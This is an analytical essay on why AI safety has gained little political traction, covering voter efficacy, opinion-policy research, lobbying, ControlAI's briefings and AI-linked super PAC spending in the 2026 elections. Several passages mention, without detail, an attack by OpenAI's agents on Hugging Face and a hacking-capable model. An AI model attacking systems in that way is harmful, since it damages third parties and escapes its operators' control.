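A voter's chance of deciding an election is the same whether they are thinking about AI, abortion, guns or immigration. Free riding also happens on other issues. For example, a gun owner who never writes to Congress keeps whatever rights other gun owners defend. Yet guns and abortion have influenced elections for decades, so the small effect of one person's effort cannot by itself explain why AI safety has had less political influence.

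It also doesn't explain the rise in AI's importance to voters that Blue Rose Research measured, because the odds of casting a deciding vote had not improved.

Low efficacy can still be part of the explanation if something helps people overcome it on other issues but not on AI safety. Visible harm is one possibility. People who see a higher electricity bill or a construction site near their home don't have to research the problem. Nothing in everyday life shows people that an advanced AI system is becoming harder to control, and most people could know about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face only from the news.

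Existing organisations are another advantage. A church or trade union has members, meetings and a mailing list, so asking its members to contact a lawmaker takes little more than an email. Dowding reports that turnout is higher where parties have strong alliances with groups, probably in part because groups make it easier for members to get information. AI safety campaigners have had to build most of their organisations from nothing, for a cause that few people had heard of a few years ago.

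Campaigning can also bring social rewards. Someone who joins a local campaign may make friends and earn their neighbours' respect, even if the campaign fails. Social pressure can also motivate people to take part. Dowding cites studies in which local campaigning significantly raised turnout, and mentions the half-serious suggestion that people vote to stop canvassers from pestering them. A person who worries about advanced AI but knows nobody else who does gets neither the rewards nor the pressure.

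Opponents of data centres have most of these advantages. They may also be more likely to affect the outcome, because a resident at a county hearing might be one of a few dozen speakers addressing a handful of officials. So low efficacy could help explain why local data centre campaigns spread faster than national AI safety campaigns, though it can't explain why AI lagged behind abortion.

Evidence from turnout gives only weak support to the idea that people participate more when they have better odds of affecting the outcome. Of 13 studies that Dowding mentions, seven found higher turnout in smaller electorates and six did not, and more people vote in national elections than in local ones. Visible harm and contact with neighbours may therefore matter more than the odds. Their separate effects are hard to measure because they usually occur together.

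### Whether people feel they have any control over AI

People's beliefs about their influence may matter more than their actual influence. Political scientists distinguish confidence in one's own ability to take part in politics from the belief that officials will respond. For example, someone may be sure they could write a persuasive letter to a lawmaker but also be certain that nobody in the lawmaker's office would read it.

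Surveys about AI mostly don't measure whether people think they can influence the law. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, more than half of US adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. A person can feel unable to avoid AI at work or on the phone and still believe that voters can change the law. Some people may want regulation because they feel they lack personal control.

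*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents saw AI as something that happens to them, which the paper connects with grievance and alienation. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

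Thinking of a problem as one's own responsibility is a different obstacle from low efficacy, because people who think this way won't even consider whether a letter to Congress would help. The researchers want to mobilise the public, and their focus groups can show how some people reason but not how many reason that way.

None of these findings shows that people feel less able to influence AI policy than gun or health care policy. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about each issue.

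### Calling or writing to a lawmaker

A vote changes the result of an election only if the candidates are within one vote of each other, but a call or letter can make a lawmaker slightly more likely to support a bill. It can also name the bill, whereas a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once. The effect of calls and letters is hard to measure because lawmakers who hear from many supporters of a bill often represent places where the bill is popular, and might have voted for it anyway.

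Daniel Bergan avoided this problem in a 2009 study of an email campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails from the campaign's supporters and compared their votes with the other legislators' votes. The emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted. Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) ran a similar experiment in Michigan, in which constituents phoned randomly chosen state legislators about a particular bill. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

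These results suggest that contacting a lawmaker can have much better odds of changing an outcome than voting. Suppose 50 callers produced a 12-point effect, or 0.24 points each, and the legislator's vote had a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the bill. Each call would then have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing the outcome. Members of Congress are probably harder to move, but even if a call affected them only a hundredth as much, the odds would still be about 1 in 2 million, as good as those of a presidential vote in Pennsylvania in 2016. However, a presidential election decides far more than one bill, so equal odds would not make the two acts equally valuable.

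The effect may not be as large for AI legislation in Congress. A member of New Hampshire's House represents only a few thousand people and may pay attention to a few emails, while a member of the US House represents more than 700,000 and has staff who handle most messages. State legislatures are also small samples, so the true effect of the Michigan calls could be well above or below 12 points. And AI developers would have good reason to respond to an effective campaign with more lobbying.

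Both experiments measured legislators' votes on bills that reached a vote. Most federal AI bills have stalled before that point. Neither experiment shows that calls from constituents can persuade congressional leaders to schedule a vote.

The experiments also do not show what one person can achieve alone, because in both cases organisers recruited people to contact legislators. Someone who expects to be the only caller may be right that the call will do little.

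### Waiting for other people to act

Whether people take part can depend on how many others already do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in 1978 with a threshold model, in which a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins.

Suppose ten neighbours all want stricter AI rules and are willing to call their representative. One will call without waiting for anyone, another will call once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to someone who waits for nine. The first call leads to the second, the second leads to the third, and the calls continue until all ten neighbours have called.

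Suppose the neighbour who was waiting for one call instead waits for two. The first person calls, but nobody else will follow a single caller, so the campaign ends. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A pollster would find all ten neighbours in favour of stricter rules in both cases, but the representative would now receive one call instead of ten.

Some people wait to act because they fear looking foolish, and others because they think lawmakers notice calls only in large numbers. Both groups need to know what others are doing. Phone calls are private, unlike marches, so organisers who want more calls may have to publicise how many people have already called.

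The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver used the term critical mass for a core of people who contribute enough to start collective action. Whether it starts depends largely on how results change as effort increases. If the first few contributions achieve most of what is possible, a few people will make them and the rest can free ride. If a lawmaker ignores the first 50 calls but takes the next 100 seriously, people have little reason to be among the first 50. The campaign may then never start unless a few people with unusual commitment or resources make the early calls.

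Marwell and Oliver also disagreed with Olson about large groups. If protecting more people doesn't take more resources, a large group has an advantage because it is more likely to contain a few exceptionally motivated people. A federal AI safety rule fits this condition well, since campaigning for it takes about the same resources however many people it protects. If one adult in 100,000 would work full time for AI safety, a town of 10,000 adults would probably have none, but a country of 260 million adults would have 2,600, who would still have to find one another.

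Thresholds are difficult to measure before people act, which makes the model easy to fit to any outcome. Whether a campaign succeeds or fails, one can explain the result afterward by how many people were willing to go first. The model therefore can't establish why AI safety lagged behind other issues, but it shows how political activity on AI could rise sharply with hardly any change in the polls.

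## Whether lawmakers follow majority opinion

When researchers compare American laws with opinion polls, the law matches what the majority wants only about half the time. So it is not unusual for a popular AI safety rule to remain unpassed by Congress. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Whether national policy follows the rich

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on US policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each change, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, and had recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and whether the government made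 the change within four years.

Gilens and Page found that support among middle-income people, considered on its own, predicted policy change fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a larger number means a stronger link), according to Bashir's (2015) review of their study. When they also accounted for high-income people and interest groups, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for high-income people and 0.56 for interest groups. Some newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

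But middle-income and high-income people usually want the same thing, which makes their influence very hard to separate. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. Bashir tested how well a method much like Gilens and Page's works when groups are this similar. He applied it to artificial data in which middle-income people had a little over half as much influence as high-income people. In more than 20% of trials, the estimated influence of middle-income people was essentially zero.

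On the other 185 proposals, where the two majorities disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rich had a clearer advantage when they wanted a change. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy ends up roughly where the middle class would want it, even if lawmakers are listening to the rich. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that, among other points, the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about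 20 outcomes in more than two decades would have been different.

#### How a group's influence can disappear from the data

Gilens had also looked separately at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this method can hide a group's influence, even though it seems a sensible way to find out whose opinion counts. Four made-up proposals illustrate the problem.

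| Proposal | Low-income support | High-income support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 35% |

High-income people support proposals A and B more than low-income people do, and C and D less. Within each pair, the proposal with more low-income support is more likely to be adopted. Across all four, though, only high-income support seems to matter, because the chance of adoption averages 35% whether low-income support is 30%, 50% or 70%.

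The government in this example may be ignoring low-income people, or it may be responding to both groups while something else, such as business lobbying, makes A and B easier to pass. The numbers fit either explanation. Enns ran simulations based on Gilens's real data and concluded that the data cannot show which income group policy follows.

He therefore analysed the public as a whole. Public opinion and the positions of business groups both predicted policy change, with no statistically significant difference between them. The data contain little information about billionaires or the heads of large companies. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to a household with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

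#### How often popular proposals fail

If richer Americans share the general support for AI rules, differences in influence between income groups cannot explain why Congress has not passed any. In the same data, according to Bashir, the government made a change within four years only 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured it, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of high-income people did.

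Combining his figures with those of Branham and colleagues gives rough overall rates. The government made about 40% of the changes that majorities of both groups favoured and 23% of those that both opposed. The outcome matched what the middle-income majority wanted on about 53% of all proposals. Public support improved a proposal's chances, but most proposals that had it still failed.

Polls first found majorities for federal AI oversight around 2023. More often than not, a proposal with that much support would still not have been adopted four years later, even if AI developers did no lobbying. Congress has become more polarised since 2002, so the odds of adoption may be lower today.

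### How often state policy matches the majority

The 50 states offer a better test in some ways, because each decides the same question separately. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. They found state policy was highly responsive to public opinion but matched the majority view only half the time.

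These findings are compatible because policy can be responsive to public opinion without being congruent with it. Policy is responsive if more support makes adoption more likely, and congruent if it matches what the majority wants. Suppose support for a rule ranges from 45% in some states to 80% in others, and each state adopts the rule once support passes 65%. Policy is then very responsive, but every state with support between 50% and 65% lacks a rule that most of its people want.

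Policy responded more strongly to public opinion, and matched the majority view more often, on more salient issues. According to the summary on the political science site Good Authority, the professionalism of a state's legislature and whether its members faced term limits were also among the largest influences. The finding on salience suggests that AI policy would move closer to majority opinion if more people cared about it. But that finding comes only from comparing issues, and salient issues such as abortion differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

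Hare and Monogan found that the gap between majority opinion and state policy on seven immigration and health issues shrank between 2008 and 2014. States were more likely to move towards the majority when it was large. A large majority supports AI safety standards, so this is mildly encouraging for people who want them, although immigration and health care were already far more prominent than AI is now.

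Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found that state policy agreed with majority opinion 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues. States choosing between two policies at random would agree with the majority half the time, so this is only nine percentage points better than chance.

Most of these studies rely on polls, in which people may answer questions they have hardly thought about. Matsusaka (2024), later published in the *Journal of Politics* (Matsusaka 2025), avoided this by studying 32 laws in nine states where citizens had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. The result in each legislator's district shows what voters there thought of the law itself. Of the 4,094 votes that legislators had cast on these laws, 66% agreed with the district's majority. Legislators went against their district about a third of the time, despite a real chance that voters would overrule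 them. They may agree with their districts more often on ordinary bills, since these laws were controversial enough for someone to organise a petition against them.

In a 2003 review of 30 earlier studies, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases examined. The effect was greater on issues that mattered more to the public, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups. In 2006, however, Burstein argued that such estimates are too high because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, and researchers can study only issues that have been polled. On the many bills that nobody polls about, the public may have no opinion for lawmakers to follow.

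### What a link between opinion and policy can show

Even a strong correlation does not prove that lawmakers followed the public. Voters may have taken their positions from lawmakers, as some may have done on data centres, or the same event may have influenced both. After the Hugging Face attack, a senator and a voter could each have read the news and independently decided that AI companies needed stricter rules. If Congress had then passed a law, the law would have matched public opinion whether or not any senator had looked at a poll.

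Policy can also match majority opinion by accident. The lack of a ban on more powerful AI systems counts as a match because most voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban, but Congress was very unlikely to pass a ban anyway.

A mismatch between policy and majority opinion is just as hard to interpret, because lawmakers may disagree with the majority, be unaware of its view, or agree with it and lose to a filibuster. Congruence studies count all three as the same failure, although campaigners would need a different remedy for each. Experiments that randomly assign which legislators hear from voters can isolate one of these causes, as the studies of constituents' calls and emails did.

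### Quiet politics

Research on business also links political influence to salience. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters follow the issue. Culpepper found that managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted, under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

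Culpepper attributed this to more than campaign donations. Politicians gain little by mastering a subject that voters ignore, so they defer to experts, who on technical subjects often work for the companies. Reporters depend on the same experts. Governments may also let informal committees with strong industry representation draft the rules. When the public starts paying attention, politicians have a reason to form their own view, and the companies' expertise gives them less influence. Culpepper contrasted this with executive pay, where public anger made it much harder for managers to get their way.

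AI has many of the features that favour quiet politics. The details of a safety law are highly technical, such as how large a change to a model should require a new test, and few people outside the companies can judge them. Officials also hear from industry far more than from anyone else. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay whose author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, cites these figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The figures measure only access, and industry may need more meetings because it has more technical details to explain.

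Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies will do worse on questions the public watches than on others. The fight over data centres fits this prediction, because construction near people's homes is too visible for local politicians to leave to experts. But voters in some places decided the question directly in November, which would have hurt the industry even if the theory were wrong.

Important details of AI legislation can also get little public attention even when the wider debate is prominent. Voters may force Congress to pass something called an AI safety law and then stop paying attention while officials and company experts settle what it requires. Developers could lose the public argument and still write much of the testing rules. Someone checking the theory against the next Congress should therefore look at a bill's definitions and exemptions, as well as whether it passes.

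### How well politicians know their voters

Politicians who want to follow public opinion have to know what it is. For a 2018 study, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American politicians to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues. In 2014, state legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, even within the same district.

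This is probably because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in the preceding years, particularly Republican legislators. A legislator who judges public opinion by these messages will think the district is more conservative than it is.

AI was not among the nine issues, and no published study appears to have measured what members of Congress believe their constituents think about AI regulation. Members could be misjudging opinion on AI in the same way, since stricter regulation of business is usually a liberal position and companies contact lawmakers constantly. They could also know that most voters want AI rules but have concluded, correctly for most of 2026, that few would base their vote on the issue.

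#### Whether better polls help

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter tried to correct legislators' misperceptions of their constituents' views. In two field experiments published in 2021, they invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated outreach, only 11% opened it. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

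An earlier experiment had a more hopeful result. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents on a spending proposal that the state legislature would soon consider. They sent the district results to a random half of one chamber's members. Those members were more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

The results may differ because Butler and Nickerson gave legislators one number about one imminent vote, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to look up opinion on a range of issues in their own time. If so, a national poll on AI standards will probably have little effect, but a district poll could matter in the week of a committee vote. Butler and Nickerson studied one proposal in New Mexico's small legislature, so applying their result to Congress is a guess.

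#### What officials do with information about AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to get legislators to engage with AI policy. Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators. Each legislator was randomly assigned an email that told a story about AI's effects, offered expert information, or just described the organisation. They recorded whether legislators followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew about as much interest as expert information, and both drew more than the plain description.

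The result, published in 2023, weakens the idea that only technical experts can get lawmakers' attention on AI. But clicking on a link is a very early step towards political influence, and staff may have done some of the clicking. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, wrote a bill or voted differently.

Local US officials have become more favourable to AI regulation. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Majorities supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most of these city and county officials have no power over AI developers, and both surveys predate the political fights of 2025 and 2026.

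### The case for persuading officials directly

If officials know little about AI and polls don't change their minds, campaigners may do better to meet them in person. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. According to the essay, good policy ideas go unused because the people who could enact them don't believe there is a problem. It also estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and recommends a ratio closer to one to one.

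The essay divides policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people are worried, convinced of the risk, pushing for safety, and willing to do so even when it hurts their own interests. It counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed losing control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Only about three are at the highest level.

The essay says that the number of such members grew from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubled about every five and a half months. But if "a handful" means five, growth to 40 over more than three years is only three doublings, or about one a year. The estimate that most top policymakers have never discussed the risk comes largely from the author's own meetings, and the author acknowledges a personal interest in the conclusion.

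The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". That count came from an exact-word search, which misses people who describe the same fear differently. A reader found that about 7% of the submissions raised concerns about loss of control, although few mentioned human extinction.

A single meeting with an official is unlikely to achieve much. The essay cites research on deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, personal conversations on people's doorsteps. Even these conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. The essay concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly, from people independent of one another, and that funders are wrong to regard this as duplication.

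One objection is that many officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours lighter regulation, reported after an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles treat talk of very powerful AI as slightly disreputable and as an American idea. One reply is that distrust of American companies is a reason to send advocates who are independent of them. Such advocates might persuade officials who distrust the companies, but they would do less to persuade those who accept that the risk is real and still think early regulation would do more harm than good, which is closer to Ball's own view.

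One participant's account of meetings with ministers' staff suggests that officials draw narrow lessons from frightening events. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, made it easier to discuss cybersecurity but not loss of control, and some staff asked whether it was just hype. This is some evidence against another objection, that a frightening event will persuade officials faster than any meeting. It is one person's account, but the Hugging Face attack did not make AI a leading issue for voters either.

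### Britain as a test

The advocacy group ControlAI has tried direct persuasion on a larger scale. It briefs politicians individually, then asks them to sign a public statement that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security and that the most powerful systems need binding regulation. More than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties have signed. In Canada, according to the 2026 essay, a single ControlAI employee used the same approach to assemble a cross-party group of MPs and prompt parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

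Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the British briefings, wrote in 2025 that very few of the first 70 or so politicians she met were up to date on AI risk, which supports the claim about low awareness. A small organisation persuaded many of them to endorse a position that might have seemed far-fetched a few years earlier, and this is good evidence that politicians will listen.

But Britain still has no law on frontier AI, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy did not list a bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto, published before most of these briefings, promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. This was the policy ControlAI wanted, but ministers kept postponing it. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

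British ministers seem to have delayed because they wanted to protect relations with Washington and attract investment, and few voters would punish them for breaking their promise. Lack of awareness is a poor explanation, since few governments have had better access to information about the risks. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and its government employs specialists who test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

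The British system also limits what a hundred signatures can do. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords more than 700, and about a third of the people in García Martínez's early briefings sat instead in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, and bills from individual members rarely pass without government support. A backbencher risks little by signing, but voting against their own party's government could end their career.

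Supporters of direct persuasion can reply that ControlAI has not yet convinced the right people, or has not convinced them firmly enough. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove, because supporters could give the same explanation for any failure to legislate. A fairer test would be whether ministers who have publicly accepted the risk introduce a bill when doing so means a dispute with the United States or with a company planning to invest.

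## What industry and safety money bought in the 2026 elections

Lawmakers also pay attention to people who can finance a campaign for or against them. In 2026 two networks of super PACs, both with donors from the AI industry, together spent about $117 million, according to counts published after the election. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules for AI, and Public First wanted stricter ones.

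### The crypto industry's model

A single-interest super PAC tries to influence policy on an issue that most voters ignore. It collects a fund large enough to worry any candidate and spends part of it on likely winners from both parties, who may later be grateful. Its advertisements talk about prices, immigration or whatever else matters to voters in the district, because the donors' own issue would win few votes. It also spends heavily to defeat one opponent, since that defeat could deter hundreds of other lawmakers from opposing the industry.

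The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). That included $10 million to attack Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the Banking Committee. Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. But Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said members of both parties were afraid the AI industry would copy Fairshake.

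Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, copied the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake. The two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their largest donors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future set up one super PAC, Think Big, to spend on Democrats and another, American Mission, to spend on Republicans. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

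Both sides supported candidates with advertisements that contained nothing about AI policy. An advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Think Big supported, praised her for standing up to drug companies. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A win for Hoyle or Maloy is therefore very weak evidence of what their voters want done about AI.

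### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future's best-known donors are Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). It has also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

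The network's stated aim is a single national framework for AI. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS, cited in HR NEWS (2026), call that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The network's donors stand to gain a lot, since Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network.

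For two months, many news outlets assumed that Anthropic's first gift would pay for election advertisements. In April the company told the newsletter Transformer that it had restricted the money to public education and policy work. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

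Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million can raise the amount that Public First Action is allowed to spend on elections. A nonprofit of this type can spend money on elections as long as that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could therefore spend nearly $40 million more from other donors on candidates.

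Anthropic says its support for stricter rules isn't self-interested, because the rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also wants transparency rules to exempt smaller developers, so it isn't asking for regulation that keeps new competitors out. But Anthropic would gain from some of the policies it supports. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has less to change when the law requires both. Limits on chip exports, and on training a model from a rival's outputs, would hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. These interests are a reason to judge the policies without relying on the company's account, though they don't make the policies wrong.

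### Checking the totals

A Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit after the election put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, a figure that came from Public First itself. Counts based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) records are much lower. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. TechCrunch put Leading the Future's share of primary spending at $27.4 million (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First.

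| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total published after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million | UA.News; Sledge |
| General elections, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | HR NEWS |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 | NDTV Profit |

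The FEC-based figures add up to about $35 million for Leading the Future and $24 million for Public First. They are lower than the groups' totals partly because they leave out spending from the last week of the campaign. They also leave out money for state candidates, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, and its nonprofit arm paid for advertisements that praised a congressman without asking anyone to vote for him. Although Public First's total is larger, it probably did not spend more than Leading the Future on direct appeals to voters in federal races.

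### Why the win rates say little

About 85% of Leading the Future's congressional candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled at the time of the count.

These rates mostly reflect which candidates each group chose. Suppose one group backs 40 incumbents who each have a 95% chance of winning with or without its money. It can expect 38 winners. Another group backs ten candidates and raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It can expect six winners, one more than without its money.

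Leading the Future's record resembles the first group's. It supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, was an exception.

Public First took more risks in primaries. It spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who beat a progressive challenger by a margin small enough that the money may have mattered. Two other winners it backed, Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote state AI laws and can bring that experience to Congress.

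Winners also don't always do what the groups that backed them hoped. Donalds supported state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, took a position closer to the network's, stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

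### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose to punish Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. Bores was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary would decide who represented it.

Think Big's advertisements mostly did not discuss AI. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts for Trump's immigration enforcement. Bores replied that he had left the company because of that work, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was one of Leading the Future's donors.

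Think Big spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, according to FEC records reviewed by Scripps News. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him by the FEC-based count, or $15 million according to Bloomberg. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts total spending for Bores at more than $19 million, including spending by a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and another backed by AI workers.

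Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39% to 35%. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed him, and he had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The industry could still claim to have beaten its first target, though supporters of AI regulation could attribute the loss to the local party establishment.

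The polls and betting odds don't show whether the attacks hurt Bores. The betting market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31% the day before the vote. Polls had him nine points behind in April, but the gap was four points or less in May. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI, and it did bring him national news coverage. But his own side's advertisements and the other candidates' loss of support could also explain his gains. Lasher's odds rose too, from 61% to 68%.

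The industry gained little in policy from Bores's defeat. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Lasher, pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Lasher had also promised to support a national moratorium on data centre construction, and in his victory speech he told both sides, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future did keep an expert on AI law out of Congress, where a knowledgeable lead sponsor for a bill can be harder to replace than a vote.

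### OpenAI's employees and the donors who withdrew

The primary caused trouble for Leading the Future inside OpenAI. In June, OpenAI said that Brockman had donated personally and that the company did not direct the network's activities, according to Gizmodo. By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports stricter rules for AI developers (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

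Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million. At the end of September he told employees that he had no plans to do so (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). His message said the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (New York Times, quoted in Truthout). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) describes the pressure behind the decision, using internal Slack messages.

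Brockman's own written explanation is unusually direct evidence of why a donor stopped giving. It shows that employees influenced him, but it doesn't show whether voters did. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

The withdrawals probably had little effect on the autumn campaign. The main super PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the whole network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election. The network could have spent much more on advertising even without Brockman's second gift.

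### The general election and South Carolina

By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. On this account, the industry kept quiet because its support could now hurt candidates.

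But Public First spent even less on general elections, though most voters agreed with its position, so fear of unpopularity can't be the whole explanation. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it preferred primaries because money does more there to raise candidates' profiles and shape their approach to AI policy. A group that wants allies in both parties also has less reason to care which party wins a general election.

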